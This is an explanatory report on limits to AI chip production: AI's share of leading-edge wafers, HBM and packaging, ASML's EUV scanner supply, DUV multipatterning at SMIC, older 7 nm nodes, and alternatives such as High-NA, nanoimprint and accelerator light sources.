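Epoch AI estimated these shares for 2025 by dividing the amount of each input used in Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon's chips by the world's supply of that input. A logic die leaves the fab about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about eight weeks before shipping. Supply was growing fast, so Epoch AI allowed for these delays and compared the chips of 2025 with logic wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025.

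It estimated the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from its 3 nm to 5 nm nodes by the price of a wafer, then adding about a tenth for other makers. That gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. It used Micron's estimates of the HBM market's value for memory and the capacity estimates above for packaging. It then converted chip sales into wafers, packages and memory, adjusted for stocks held by Nvidia and AMD, and repeated the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

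The four designers used over 90 percent of the packaging and HBM but only about 12 percent of the logic wafers (roughly 400,000 wafers). Many of the inputs to these estimates are guesses, including yields and the number of chips behind each company's revenue. Epoch AI also left out inventories held by Google and Amazon, so the true percentages may be slightly higher. But errors like these are very unlikely to account for the gap between 12 and 90 percent.

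| Input | Year | AI's share | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 2025 | over 90% | Four designers (Epoch AI) |
| HBM, by value | 2025 | over 90% | Four designers (Epoch AI) |
| Logic wafers, 3 to 5 nm | 2025 | about 12% | Four designers (Epoch AI) |
| EUV passes | 2025 | 20–25% | The whole "AI ecosystem" (Haubert) |
| TSMC's 3 nm wafers | 2026 | just under 60% | AI chips, their CPUs and networking (Chiam and colleagues) |
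| TSMC's 3 nm wafers | 2027 | 86% | The same |

The 12 percent figure for AI's share of logic covers three process generations, while the 60 percent figure covers only 3 nm, which Apple dominated until AI chips moved there in 2026. The later figures also include CPUs and networking chips. These differences mean that AI's share did not jump from 12 to 60 percent in a year.

AI's share of EUV passes matters most for scanners, and it is the least certain figure. Enverus expects it to reach only about 30 percent by 2030, with most of AI's growth coming from new scanners instead of existing capacity. That share looks too low, because AI chips are already pushing phone chips out of 3 nm and HBM is taking a growing part of DRAM production. For 30 percent to be right, phones, PCs and ordinary servers would have to take most of the new EUV capacity at 2 nm and in memory.

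### Growing by taking wafers from phones

While AI's share is rising, AI chip production can grow much faster than the fabs do:

**Growth in AI wafers = growth in all wafers × new share ÷ old share**

Suppose fabs can make 100 leading-edge wafers, of which 12 go to AI. Total capacity grows by 25 percent a year, and AI's share reaches 60 percent after three years. AI's wafers then multiply by 1.95 × 5, or 9.8, which is 114 percent a year:

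| Year | All wafers | AI wafers | AI's share | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12 | 12% | 88 |
| 1 | 125 | 26 | 21% | 99 |
| 2 | 156 | 55 | 35% | 101 |
| 3 | 195 | 117 | 60% | 78 |
| 4, at the same pace | 244 | 251 | 103% | less than nothing |

Other users get more wafers in the first two years, and in the third they have only 11 percent fewer than at the start. But in the fourth year AI would need more wafers than the fabs can make. If its share stopped at 86 percent, it would get 210 wafers that year, 79 percent more than the year before. From the fifth year on, its supply could grow by only 25 percent a year, the same rate as the fabs' output.

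A scanner shortage can thus stay hidden for years. The fabs in the example grow as fast in year five as in year one, but AI developers feel the limit only when there are no more wafers to take from other buyers.

Patel thinks that point has almost arrived, but his own firm's figures leave room for AI to get more wafers. Raising AI's share of 3 nm wafers from 60 to 86 percent would give it 43 percent more of them, even if TSMC added no capacity. Phones are also moving to 2 nm, which AI chips will be able to use later. TSMC may slow the shift, though. Patel says it would rather give wafers to server CPUs than to most AI chips, because it expects steadier demand for the CPUs. Nvidia got round this by committing early to orders it couldn't cancel.

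Shifting memory production from consumer devices to HBM would add less HBM than it first appears. Patel says that consumer devices still account for more than half of memory demand. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent cut in sales of consumer devices would free DRAM equal to nearly 80 percent of 2026's HBM demand, measured in bits. But each bit of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, so the same wafers would yield only 20 to 27 percent more HBM. They expect a cut of only 10 to 15 percent, and a 10 percent cut would yield about a tenth more HBM.

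By the same figures, HBM makes up about 9 percent of DRAM bits but already takes roughly a quarter of the wafers, because each bit needs three to four times the area of ordinary DRAM. Memory makers also have less reason to switch capacity to HBM than they used to, because ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable by March.

### Patel's forecast and ASML's promise

In March 2026 Patel forecast that scanners would become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. On April 22 Fouquet promised that ASML would avoid becoming the bottleneck. As Sterling and Vifflin reported, he told shareholders that late deliveries were the biggest threat to ASML's position, because customers would look for other suppliers or technologies.

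ASML's tone changed over the following months. That spring, Fouquet told Reuters that he expected bottlenecks here and there along the whole supply chain (*ASML CEO sees tight supply in booming chip market*). At a conference in Antwerp, he asked whether ASML would be the bottleneck and replied that "there is a bottleneck" (Vels, 2026, *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*). By October he accepted that, even with its planned increases, ASML would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028.

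ASML had kept up with Patel's forecast, but demand had risen faster. He had expected ASML to build a little over 100 EUV machines a year by the end of the decade, and the company now hopes to pass that in 2028.

The orders also look more solid than in the last shortage. KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* reports that ASML now asks for down payments that Dassen called "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. ASML is holding off on accepting orders for 2029 and 2030, partly to leave room for later customers, which suggests it isn't worried about filling its factory.

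But even if scanners are short in 2027, chipmakers may not have clean rooms ready for the missing machines. Patel himself expects clean rooms to be the bigger problem until the end of that year. In July TSMC said it didn't expect equipment supply to hold back its expansion. TSMC is one of ASML's biggest customers and may get its scanners even when others wait, so its statement is weaker evidence about the memory makers.

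Fouquet also told investors in October that suppliers, including Zeiss, were not the limiting factor. If he is right, ASML is limited by its own assembly and installation, which are easier to expand than mirror production. But he was probably talking about the increases ASML has planned, not the couple of hundred machines a year that Patel thinks are needed.

All of these sources have something to gain. Patel sells data on chip supply, and when the interviewer asked how much computing power Google would have, he answered "Buy my data." Predictions of shortages make that data more valuable. Enverus also offers its full analysis only to subscribers. In April, ASML had reason to promise plenty of machines because it wanted to keep customers from backing rivals. By October, it had more to gain from a shortage, which supported higher prices and large down payments. TSMC wants its customers to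 believe that it can expand. KSL quotes an investor who calls ASML "now the bottleneck" and works for a firm that owns ASML shares.

The down payments are stronger evidence, because chipmakers lose that money if they don't need the machines. A scanner shortage is therefore likely in 2028, the early end of Patel's forecast. In 2026 clean rooms and memory were clearly the tighter limits, and in 2027 scanners and clean rooms may limit production about equally. The new memory fabs will be a good test when they open in late 2027 and 2028. If finished clean rooms there stand empty because ASML can't deliver, scanners will have become the limit.

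## Older machines and older nodes: multipatterning with DUV

If EUV scanners run short in 2028, chipmakers could go back to DUV immersion for some of the layers they now print with EUV. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips entirely with DUV. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, still uses only DUV because export controls stop it from buying EUV machines. But using DUV for these layers takes many more steps per wafer, and it gets harder with each node. Chipmakers could also make AI chips on older nodes that need little or no EUV, but this would take more silicon and electricity for the same computing.

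### How to print lines closer together than the scanner can

One immersion exposure can print parallel lines about 80 nm apart, measured from centre to centre. Suppose a layer needs them 40 nm apart. The simplest kind of multipatterning splits them between two masks:

1. It exposes the first mask and etches those lines into a hard film on top of the wafer.
2. It strips the resist, applies a new coat and exposes the second mask, whose lines fall between the first ones.
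3. It etches these into the same film, then uses the combined pattern to etch the layer below.

The main weakness of multipatterning is alignment. If the second exposure lands 3 nm to one side, gaps that should all be 20 nm wide alternate between 17 and 23 nm. The narrower gaps are more likely to leak current or close. A third mask can bring the lines even closer together, but it adds another chance of misalignment.

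Self-aligned double patterning avoids this problem by getting two lines from each printed one:

1. The fab prints lines 20 nm wide and 80 nm apart.
2. It deposits an even film, 20 nm thick, over the tops and sides of the lines and the gaps between them.
3. It etches straight down, which clears the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing against the sides.
4. It removes the original lines, so that only the thin walls on either side of each one remain.

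A single exposure has now produced twice as many lines, 40 nm apart. The thickness of the film sets their positions, so the fab doesn't need a second exposure, which could be misaligned. In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the fab repeats steps 2 to 4 with a thinner film, using the walls as the starting lines, to get lines 20 nm apart.

Both versions produce only long parallel lines. A circuit needs lines that stop and start, so the fab has to expose one or more extra masks to cut them, and it has to align those cuts. An error in the first exposure also affects the final pattern. If the printed lines come out 2 nm too wide, the spacing of the final lines alternates between 42 and 38 nm.

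SMIC's newest process, N+3, uses both versions. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030, and measured it under an electron microscope (*Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*). The fins of its transistors are about 32 nm apart, which is consistent with printing a pattern at 128 nm spacing and halving that spacing twice. The finest wires are 32.5 nm apart, too close for double patterning, and their widths alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm, which is typical of quadruple patterning. TSMC's comparable process, N6, needs only double patterning for its finest wires.

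### What one EUV exposure turns into

When TSMC presented its 5 nm process in 2019, it wrote that each EUV layer replaced more than four immersion layers, but the presenter said more than three, according to SemiWiki. Cutress (2019), in *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, put the number at four or five. Cutress also estimated that the process used 75 to 80 masks and would have needed at least 110 without EUV, so EUV saved 30 to 35. Because the EUV layers need masks too, they replaced 40 to 50 immersion exposures on every wafer. That is close to the published figures, at about four per layer if there were ten EUV layers and about three if there were 15, as SemiWiki estimated.

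At 7 nm, each EUV exposure replaces about three DUV exposures. TSMC's first process with EUV, a version of 7 nm, could use it on up to four layers, according to CDRinfo's *TSMC Tapes out First 5nm Chip, Outlines Packaging Techniques*. CDRinfo reported that this cut the number of masks by about 10 percent. SemiWiki estimates that the all-DUV version uses 78 masks, so the total fell by about eight even after adding four EUV masks, which means those four replaced about 12 DUV masks. ASML's own estimate for 7 nm is nearly four DUV exposures per EUV exposure, but ASML was trying to sell EUV machines.

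Much of the extra work in multipatterning happens outside the scanner. SemiAnalysis describes a metal layer at Intel that took three low-NA EUV exposures and more than 40 process steps in total.

The wafer also spends longer in the fab. If 80 masks take three months, 35 more would add nearly six weeks at the same pace. Each added step can also ruin some dies. If every extra mask, with its etching and deposition, spoils 1 percent of the dies, then 35 extra masks leave only 70 percent of the dies that would otherwise have worked (0.99³⁵ = 0.70). At half a percent, 84 percent are left. Conversely, TSMC says that moving a 7 nm design to N6, which uses some EUV, raises yield even if the die stays the same size, because the process has fewer masks.

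These losses raise prices. Asia Times cites an early report that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for similar nodes. That premium may understate SMIC's extra cost, since the Chinese government supports the company.

### How many immersion scanners replace one EUV scanner

Immersion scanners make up for some of the extra exposures by working faster. ASML's main models will expose 330 wafers per hour from 2027, compared with 230 for the 3800E. The number needed is:

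**Immersion scanners per EUV scanner = immersion exposures per EUV exposure × passes per EUV scanner ÷ passes per immersion scanner**

At its specified speed and 95 percent availability, an immersion scanner makes 2.7 million passes a year. If it loses 15 percent of its working time to tests and waiting, as in the middle case for EUV, it makes 2.3 million. That assumes higher doses don't slow the scanner, which is optimistic but much closer to the truth for DUV than for EUV.

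| Chip | Immersion exposures per EUV exposure | Both at specified speed | Middle case for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 nm | 4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 nm, high estimate | 5 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

SMIC's fab in Shanghai suggests that real immersion scanners do less than this. Dylan Patel said in a 2024 interview, *How the semiconductor industry actually works*, that the fab had 45 to 50 high-end immersion machines, enough for as many as 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. That is 14,400 to 16,000 wafers per machine each year. A 7 nm wafer made without EUV needs more than 80 exposures, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Fab Challenges*. Even if immersion scanners made 80 of them, each machine would make only about 1.2 million passes a year. At that rate, replacing one EUV scanner in the middle case would take 2.5 immersion scanners at 7 nm and 3.3 at 5 nm. SMIC's machines are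 older, though, and newer ones should make more passes.

As EUV scanners have sped up, multipatterning has come to need more immersion scanners to replace each one. In 2019, Cutress gave speeds of 175 wafers per hour for EUV and 300 for immersion. At those speeds, replacing each EUV exposure with four immersion exposures took 2.3 immersion scanners for every EUV scanner. At today's speeds, it takes 2.8.

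By the table's figures for 7 and 5 nm, replacing the 65 low-NA EUV scanners planned for 2026 would take 85 to 170 immersion machines. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in total that year. It may increase this to 170 in 2027 and 220 in 2028, but few will be spare because fabs need most of them for memory and for the coarser layers of the same advanced chips. Nikon also makes immersion scanners, but it is a much smaller supplier. Immersion output should still be easier to expand than EUV output because the lenses and light sources for immersion machines are mature products.

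### What China has made without EUV

SMIC's progress is the best evidence of how far DUV can go. Its N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6 but half as many as the N3P process used for Rubin. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that SMIC's process falls well short of commercial 5 nm processes.

The Kirin 9030's node compares less well on energy efficiency than on density. The STEEL Team compared the chip's fastest core with a low-power core from Apple and found that Apple's did 20 percent more integer work while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, which is more than five times as much work per watt. Part of the gap comes from Huawei's core design rather than the node.

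Yields are harder to establish, because neither SMIC nor its customers publish them. Tom's Hardware reports that about four in five of the AI dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, miss their targets. Some of those may still work well enough for cheaper products. Yields are lowest for large dies. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. This probably explains why Huawei shrank the dies in its AI chips from about 665 to 400 square millimetres when it began to rely more on SMIC.

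Estimates of SMIC's volume differ widely. SemiAnalysis forecast capacity of 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below for 2026, and called that conservative. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, citing people briefed on the plans, put all of China's advanced output below 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one or two years. One of its sources mentioned another 500,000 by 2030. Some of the gap may be the difference between capacity and actual output. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, is only starting production at 7 nm and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

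Even the low figure is enough for Huawei's current AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million in 2026, including 1.07 million from the new Ascend 950 series. Each chip in that series has two 400-square-millimetre dies, and about 138 such dies fit on a wafer. If only 20 percent of the dies work, Huawei needs about 6,500 wafers a month for the series. The tighter limit is HBM, which China has barely begun to make. Huawei has worked around this limit for 750,000 of the chips by using slower memory and intending them for processing prompts, which depends less on memory speed.

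Epoch AI estimates that all those chips together provide less than 4 percent of the computing power that Nvidia will ship in 2026. So DUV has let China make many AI chips, but they are weak.

SMIC can probably go one or two steps further. The STEEL Team thinks a future N+4 process could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm, but more of its wires would need quadruple patterning. Each change looks feasible alone, but together they would make N+4 harder than N+3. Huawei also plans to stack two layers of logic in its AI chips by 2030, which would raise the number of transistors per package without requiring finer lines.

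China still depends on imported scanners for all this. Dylan Patel says all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm capacity uses ASML's DUV machines. A Bernstein analyst quoted by Nikkei Asia says China's toolmakers have made meaningful progress except in lithography. Patel is sure that China will have a fully domestic DUV scanner by 2030 and says it could build around 100 a year, though he calls that figure "a shot in the dark". He also distinguishes a working machine from one that a fab can rely on every day. China's first domestic immersion scanners may therefore add much less capacity than one would expect from their number.

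### Should AI chips go back to 7 nm?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel in early 2026, asked why the rest of the world couldn't use older nodes too. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. He put the B100, from the Blackwell generation, at a little over 1,000 trillion, only about three times as many. Part of that gain came from better design, which Nvidia could also use at 7 nm. He guessed that TSMC could make about as many 7 nm wafers as 3 nm wafers, around 150,000 a month each. Even with half as much computing per wafer, he thought, the 7 nm wafers might supply another 50 or 100 gigawatts of chips.

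Dylan Patel agreed that this could happen if computing became valuable enough, but thought it was unlikely. One objection was that Nvidia no longer designs its chips for 16-bit numbers, so the comparison leaves out most of the progress. That is correct, but a new 7 nm chip could use shorter number formats too.

His main objection was that data moves much more slowly between chips than inside them. Inside a chip, it moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes per second, compared with about one terabyte per second between chips in a rack and about a tenth of that between racks. A large model runs on many chips at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used 160 GPUs to serve one of its models. If each chip holds fewer transistors, the model has to be spread over more chips, and more of its data has to move over the slower connections between them.

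As evidence, he cited his 20-fold gap between Hopper and Blackwell, which applies to DeepSeek's model and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens per second.

But Hopper and Blackwell use nearly the same process, so the node can't explain the gap between them. Faster links, better packaging and more suitable number formats can therefore improve a chip enormously without smaller transistors. This supports Dwarkesh Patel's case at least as much as the opposing one. Blackwell connects 72 GPUs at full speed, while a Hopper server usually connects eight, and a designer could also connect 72 or more 7 nm chips.

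The gap also depends on the test conditions. Epoch AI cites measurements in which a single Blackwell rack became nearly five times as fast when only its software changed. A comparison at a lower speed per user, or with different software, could give a number much smaller than 20.

Spreading a model over more chips still reduces performance. A 7 nm die holds about 45 percent as many transistors as a 3 nm die of the same size, so matching a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs would take about 160 similar packages made at 7 nm. Huawei already links 384 chips across 16 racks so that all of them can communicate at full speed at once. Each of its links carries 0.4 terabytes per second, compared with 1.8 for Rubin, but its chips have less data to exchange because they are slower. Huawei hasn't published enough results to show how much performance such a system loses.

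Dwarkesh Patel also suggested putting more dies in one package. Dylan Patel replied that any packaging improvement for 7 nm chips would also work for 3 nm chips. This is a good reason to prefer 3 nm while 3 nm wafers are available. Once AI developers have bought all of those, the alternative to a 7 nm chip is no chip, so 7 nm chips can be worth buying even if they are worse than 3 nm chips.

Dwarkesh Patel's claim that the process itself contributed little is too strong, though. Dylan Patel gave two figures for Blackwell's speed. At the higher one, 2,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, each of Blackwell's two large dies does 3.2 times as much as the A100's single die. TSMC's 5 nm process, on which Blackwell's is based, is 1.84 times as dense as the 7 nm process used for the A100. Density therefore explains about half of the gain per die, and everything else contributed a factor of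 about 1.7.

### How much computing this could add

TSMC's figures for 5 nm give a 30 percent cut in power from 7 nm at the same speed. Dylan Patel estimated in 2024 that going from 5 nm to 3 nm saves about another 20 percent per transistor. Together:

**1 ÷ (0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 1.8**

For the same work, a 7 nm chip therefore needs about 2.2 times as much silicon as a 3 nm chip and about 1.8 times as much electricity, before counting the extra communication.

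Suppose TSMC has 150,000 wafers a month at each node and AI takes half of the 7 nm wafers. Those 900,000 wafers a year would carry as many transistors as about 410,000 wafers at 3 nm. AI already gets just under 60 percent of the 3 nm wafers, or about 1.1 million a year on the same assumption. The older fabs would therefore add nearly 40 percent to AI's computing power and raise the electricity needed by nearly 70 percent. If communication wasted half of the added computing, the gain would be about 20 percent for the same increase in electricity. Assuming that AI gets half of the 7 nm wafers is also generous, because other customers still need many of them.

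Memory could limit the gain further. Logic accounts for about 60 percent of the EUV passes in a gigawatt of Rubin chips by Dylan Patel's count, but only about a third by the lower estimate of 1.2 million passes. Moving the logic to 7 nm saves those passes but not the ones for DRAM. If the 7 nm chips had as much memory per watt as Rubin, they would save only 28 percent of the EUV passes for the same computing by Patel's count, and they would use more EUV than Rubin by the lower estimate. The 7 nm chips make sense only with less memory per watt or with DRAM that needs few EUV layers.

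Building new 7 nm fabs could add more, but slowly. ASML might ship 90 more immersion machines in 2028 than in 2026. If no other fab needed them, those 90 machines could support about 1.3 million wafers a year at SMIC's rate, which would hold as many transistors as about 600,000 wafers at 3 nm. The new fabs would also need clean rooms and many etching and deposition machines, and their chips would use 1.8 times the power.

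A cheaper option is to keep making 3 nm chips and move only their coarsest EUV layers back to DUV. If a fab moved five of the 20 EUV layers, a gigawatt would need 275,000 fewer EUV passes by Patel's count, and the same EUV scanners could make 16 percent more chips. At three immersion exposures per layer, the moved layers would take about a third of one immersion scanner's yearly output for each gigawatt. The chips would need no more power, but the fab would have to requalify the process and would probably lose some yield.

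The existing 7 nm fabs could give AI perhaps 10 to 40 percent more computing power than it gets from 3 nm wafers now, but each operation would use roughly twice as much electricity or more. This one-time gain would equal about a year of growth in the EUV fleet.

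## High-NA, nanoimprint, new light sources and rival EUV machines

DUV can take over some of the coarser EUV layers, but not the finest ones. Several new machines might be able to print those. Some would still depend on ASML's factory and Zeiss's mirrors, so they could add output only by getting more from each set of mirrors. Others avoid these suppliers but have yet to make advanced chips in volume, and EUV's history is a guide to how long that takes.

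### How long EUV took

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and needed nearly two more decades before its machines made commercial chips, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026).

| Stage of EUV | Year | Years until volume production |
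|---|---|---|
| First working prototype | 2001 | 18 |
| First machines shipped | 2006 | 13 |
| Pre-production scanner | 2010 | 9 |
| First volume-production model | 2017 | 2 |
| Commercial chips | 2019 | 0 |

This is only one case, and a newcomer could be faster or slower. A company copying ASML today knows that EUV works in production, which ASML didn't know while developing it. But ASML had two decades of experience selling scanners, and its customers helped pay for the research.

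### High-NA: fewer exposures from the same suppliers

ASML builds High-NA scanners, and Zeiss makes their mirrors. A High-NA scanner collects a wider cone of light than a standard scanner, so it can print in one exposure some patterns that a standard scanner has to split between two or three. It therefore raises output only where it reduces the number of exposures.

High-NA machines process wafers at about the same rate as low-NA ones. HotHardware's *Intel Sets Chipmaking Milestone With First High NA EUV Tool* gives 175 wafers per hour for the latest High-NA model, the EXE:5200B. At High-NA's specified dose of 50 mJ/cm², a low-NA 3800E would expose about 170. Intel expects the sharper image to let fabs use less light on some layers, which would raise throughput slightly.

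High-NA machines also cost more. *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025) puts the price at $400 million, compared with $225 million for a low-NA machine that year. At equal speed, a High-NA exposure has to replace 1.8 low-NA exposures to pay for itself, before counting savings on etching and deposition. A High-NA mirror also probably takes about twice as long to make as a standard one. If mirror production limits how many machines can be built, High-NA therefore adds output only on layers that would otherwise need more than two exposures.

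Few layers need multiple low-NA exposures. Suppose a future node has 20 EUV layers, and three of them need three low-NA exposures each. A wafer then needs 17 + 9 = 26 low-NA passes. Using High-NA for those three layers cuts the total to 20 passes (17 low-NA and three High-NA), or 23 percent fewer. That would be a useful saving, but it falls to 12 percent if each High-NA pass uses twice as much of Zeiss's capacity as a low-NA pass.

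**The half-size field** is a particular problem for AI chips. At a higher NA, the cones of light reaching and leaving the mask would overlap. To keep them apart, the optics shrink the mask's image eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold. A mask of the usual size then covers a field of only 26 by 16.5 millimetres, or 429 square millimetres, which is too small for Rubin's compute dies of about 800 square millimetres.

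A chipmaker can print each half of a large die from a separate mask and join the halves on the wafer (stitching), but any wire that crosses the seam has to line up to within about a nanometre. It can also design smaller dies, which raises yield but means more data has to travel between dies. DRAM dies are small enough to fit in the half-size field, so memory makers can avoid the problem.

Larger masks would restore the full field. In September 2026, ASML and TSMC started a consortium to move the industry from 6-inch to 12-inch masks, with a pilot line by 2031 and scanners ready for production by 2033 (ASML, 2026). Mask makers will need new blanks, writers and inspection machines, some of which also come from near-monopolies.

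**Intel was first to use High-NA in volume production.** Its first machine was in place by April 2024, according to More Than Moore's *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*. In July 2026, ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* that Intel was using High-NA on certain layers of some laptop processors, with yields matching those from low-NA machines. Intel can print these layers on either kind of scanner, which suggests that High-NA is replacing low-NA exposures one for one. Intel's production use is good evidence that the machine works reliably, but it doesn't yet show any saving.

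By September, Intel and ASML had put more than a million wafers through High-NA machines, according to ASML (2026), though that count includes wafers used in tests and research. Low-NA machines had exposed 111 million wafers by the end of 2022.

Samsung plans to use High-NA for DRAM production by 2028, according to ASML (2026), and SK Hynix is aiming for the same year, according to Euronext. TSMC intends to start in 2030, using 6-inch masks at first. Because TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, High-NA will probably do little to improve AI logic chips before 2030.

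ASML will have sold only about a dozen High-NA machines by the end of 2026, including the four or five planned for that year. Even if each did the work of three low-NA machines, together they would match about 36 of them, or about a tenth of the low-NA fleet. Hyper-NA would raise the NA again, but ASML's Jos Benschop doesn't expect the industry to need it until the second half of the 2030s, according to Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV*. It would use the same basic machine as High-NA, so it wouldn't bring in new suppliers either.

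### Nanoimprint: stamping the pattern

Nanoimprint needs neither EUV light nor Zeiss's mirrors. Canon's machine presses a quartz stamp, called a template, straight into liquid resist. Koch and Patel (2025), in *Nanoimprint Lithography*, describe the steps:

1. An inkjet head places droplets of resist where the pattern needs them, in about a third of a second.
2. The machine bends the template slightly so that its centre touches first and pushes the air and excess resist outwards.
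3. The resist fills the pattern while the machine adjusts the template's position.
4. A flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resist, and the machine lifts the template off.

Canon's nanoimprint machine takes about 1.3 seconds to print each field, and changing wafers and measuring adds another 10 percent. A wafer with 96 fields therefore takes 137 seconds, which gives 26 wafers an hour, close to Canon's maximum of 25. Canon sells the machine as a set of four cells, which together print up to 100 wafers an hour. Two or three sets could match the 230 wafers an hour specified for ASML's 3800E EUV scanner. Koch and Patel think a set costs about a tenth as much as an EUV scanner, and Canon claims that it uses 90 percent less power.

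The resolution also looks good. Canon's FPA-1200NZ2C can print lines as narrow as 14 nm, and Canon expects to reach 10 nm with better templates. The problems are alignment and defects.

Canon specifies an alignment error of up to 4 nm. A common rule of thumb allows an error of 10 percent of the feature size, or 1.4 nm for a 14 nm line. ASML's latest EUV machines achieve about 0.9 nm. Koch and Patel think Canon could fix this, perhaps with major changes to the machine.

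Template wear is harder to solve. Repeated stamping breaks off the template's tiny raised features, and each break can put the same defect on every later chip. Customers who tried the machine told Koch and Patel that a template lasts for about 50 wafers. A scanner's mask lasts for well over 100,000 wafers because nothing touches it. A set of four cells processing 100 wafers an hour would use up about 48 templates a day.

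Canon claims templates last more than ten times as long. PatSnap, which sells patent data, cites a Canon test in which a template lasted 81 lots, or about 2,000 wafers at the usual 25 per lot. But Canon used a test pattern, so the customers' figure is a better guide to template life in production.

Fabs also have to check templates for defects, and one inspection takes about as long as a template lasts. Koch and Patel estimate that inspecting every template for a single modern fab would take roughly as many mask inspection machines as the world makes in a year. Nanoimprint could therefore replace the shortage of scanners with a shortage of inspection machines. Fabs could inspect only a sample of templates, but they would then have to find out by experiment how many defects they miss.

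Sales have been slow. Canon launched the machine in October 2023 and reported shipping one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium, in September 2024 (Canon, 2024). Kioxia, a maker of flash memory, and Micron have been testing the technology, and both continue to list defects and template life among its problems. Neither company uses much EUV, so if they adopted nanoimprint, it would free very few EUV scanners for AI chips.

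Suppliers are still working on nanoimprint. The Japanese printing company DNP plans to mass-produce templates in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. In China, Prinano says it can make optical chips with nanoimprint, but Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, reports doubts about volume and yield. Canon is also launching a new optical machine. 辛 (2026), in *时隔24年，佳能再次推出ArF干式半导体光刻机新产品*, reports that Canon will take orders from December 2026 for its first new dry 193 nm scanner in 24 years. The scanner could print only the coarser layers.

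### A particle accelerator as the light source

xLight, an American start-up chaired by Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger, wants to replace the tin droplets in ASML's scanners with a free-electron laser. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them between two rows of magnets whose poles alternate. The electrons swing from side to side and give off light, which pushes them into bunches, and the bunches then shine far more brightly together. The wavelength is:

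**λ = magnet spacing × (1 + K²/2) ÷ (2γ²)**

Here K measures the strength of the magnets, and γ is the electrons' total energy divided by their energy at rest. If the magnet pattern repeats every 3 centimetres and K = 1, producing 13.5 nm light takes a γ of about 1,290, or an electron energy of 660 million electronvolts. That requires a large accelerator outside the fab. Raising the energy by 40 percent would halve the wavelength, so the same kind of source could later print finer patterns if somebody developed mirrors and resists for the shorter wavelength.

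xLight plans to feed up to 20 scanners from one laser. Gelsinger has said this could raise wafer output by 30 to 40 percent, as quoted in IBS Electronics' *U.S. Finalizes $150M CHIPS Award for xLight to Advance Next-Generation EUV Lithography* (2026). One laser would then add as much capacity as six to eight new scanners without using any more of ASML's assembly space. It would also do without TRUMPF's lasers.

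But the light still has to reflect off Zeiss's mirrors, and ASML's 1,000-watt source should bring a similar gain. To do clearly better, xLight would have to deliver, say, 2,000 watts to each scanner. A 3800E could then expose about 310 wafers an hour at 60 mJ/cm², compared with 230 at 1,000 watts. This would require its first mirror to absorb at least 600 watts without losing its shape. Patel and colleagues expect mirror heating and stage speed to limit the gain.

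Gelsinger's figures are predictions, because the project is at an early stage. As of October 2025, xLight hadn't exposed any wafers. In June, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a final award of $150 million for a prototype in Albany, New York, which xLight expects to use from 2028. The company was trying to raise another $350 million that month, according to *xLight EUV bet* (Dina, 2026).

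### Substrate's X-rays

Substrate, a start-up near San Francisco, is trying to replace the whole scanner. It uses a particle accelerator to make X-rays with a shorter wavelength than EUV, and plans to run its machines in its own fabs instead of selling them. MIT researchers made working devices with X-ray lithography in 1972, and IBM made chips with it in the 1990s. Chipmakers dropped it because lithography at longer wavelengths kept improving and X-rays are very hard to focus.

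Patel and colleagues compare the company's claims with what it has shown:

| | Substrate's claim | What Substrate has shown, or what chips need |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Equal to High-NA, with one exposure per layer at 2 nm and beyond | Lines 12 nm wide but 36 nm apart; the finest layers need 20 to 22 nm |
| Alignment error | 1.6 nm or less | Critical layers need about 1.0 to 1.2 nm |
| Cost | Leading-edge wafers at half the present cost | Their own model finds a saving of 25 percent, on favourable assumptions |
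| Throughput | "High" | No published wafers per hour |
| Defects | None given | No published yield |

Substrate exposed its samples at American national laboratories, and the images look good. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say outside contacts have also told them that the machine is real. Their firm has worked with Substrate since 2022, though they say the analysts who wrote the technical part had no access to confidential information. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, is far more sceptical and points out that Substrate has raised $100 million and has no product for sale.

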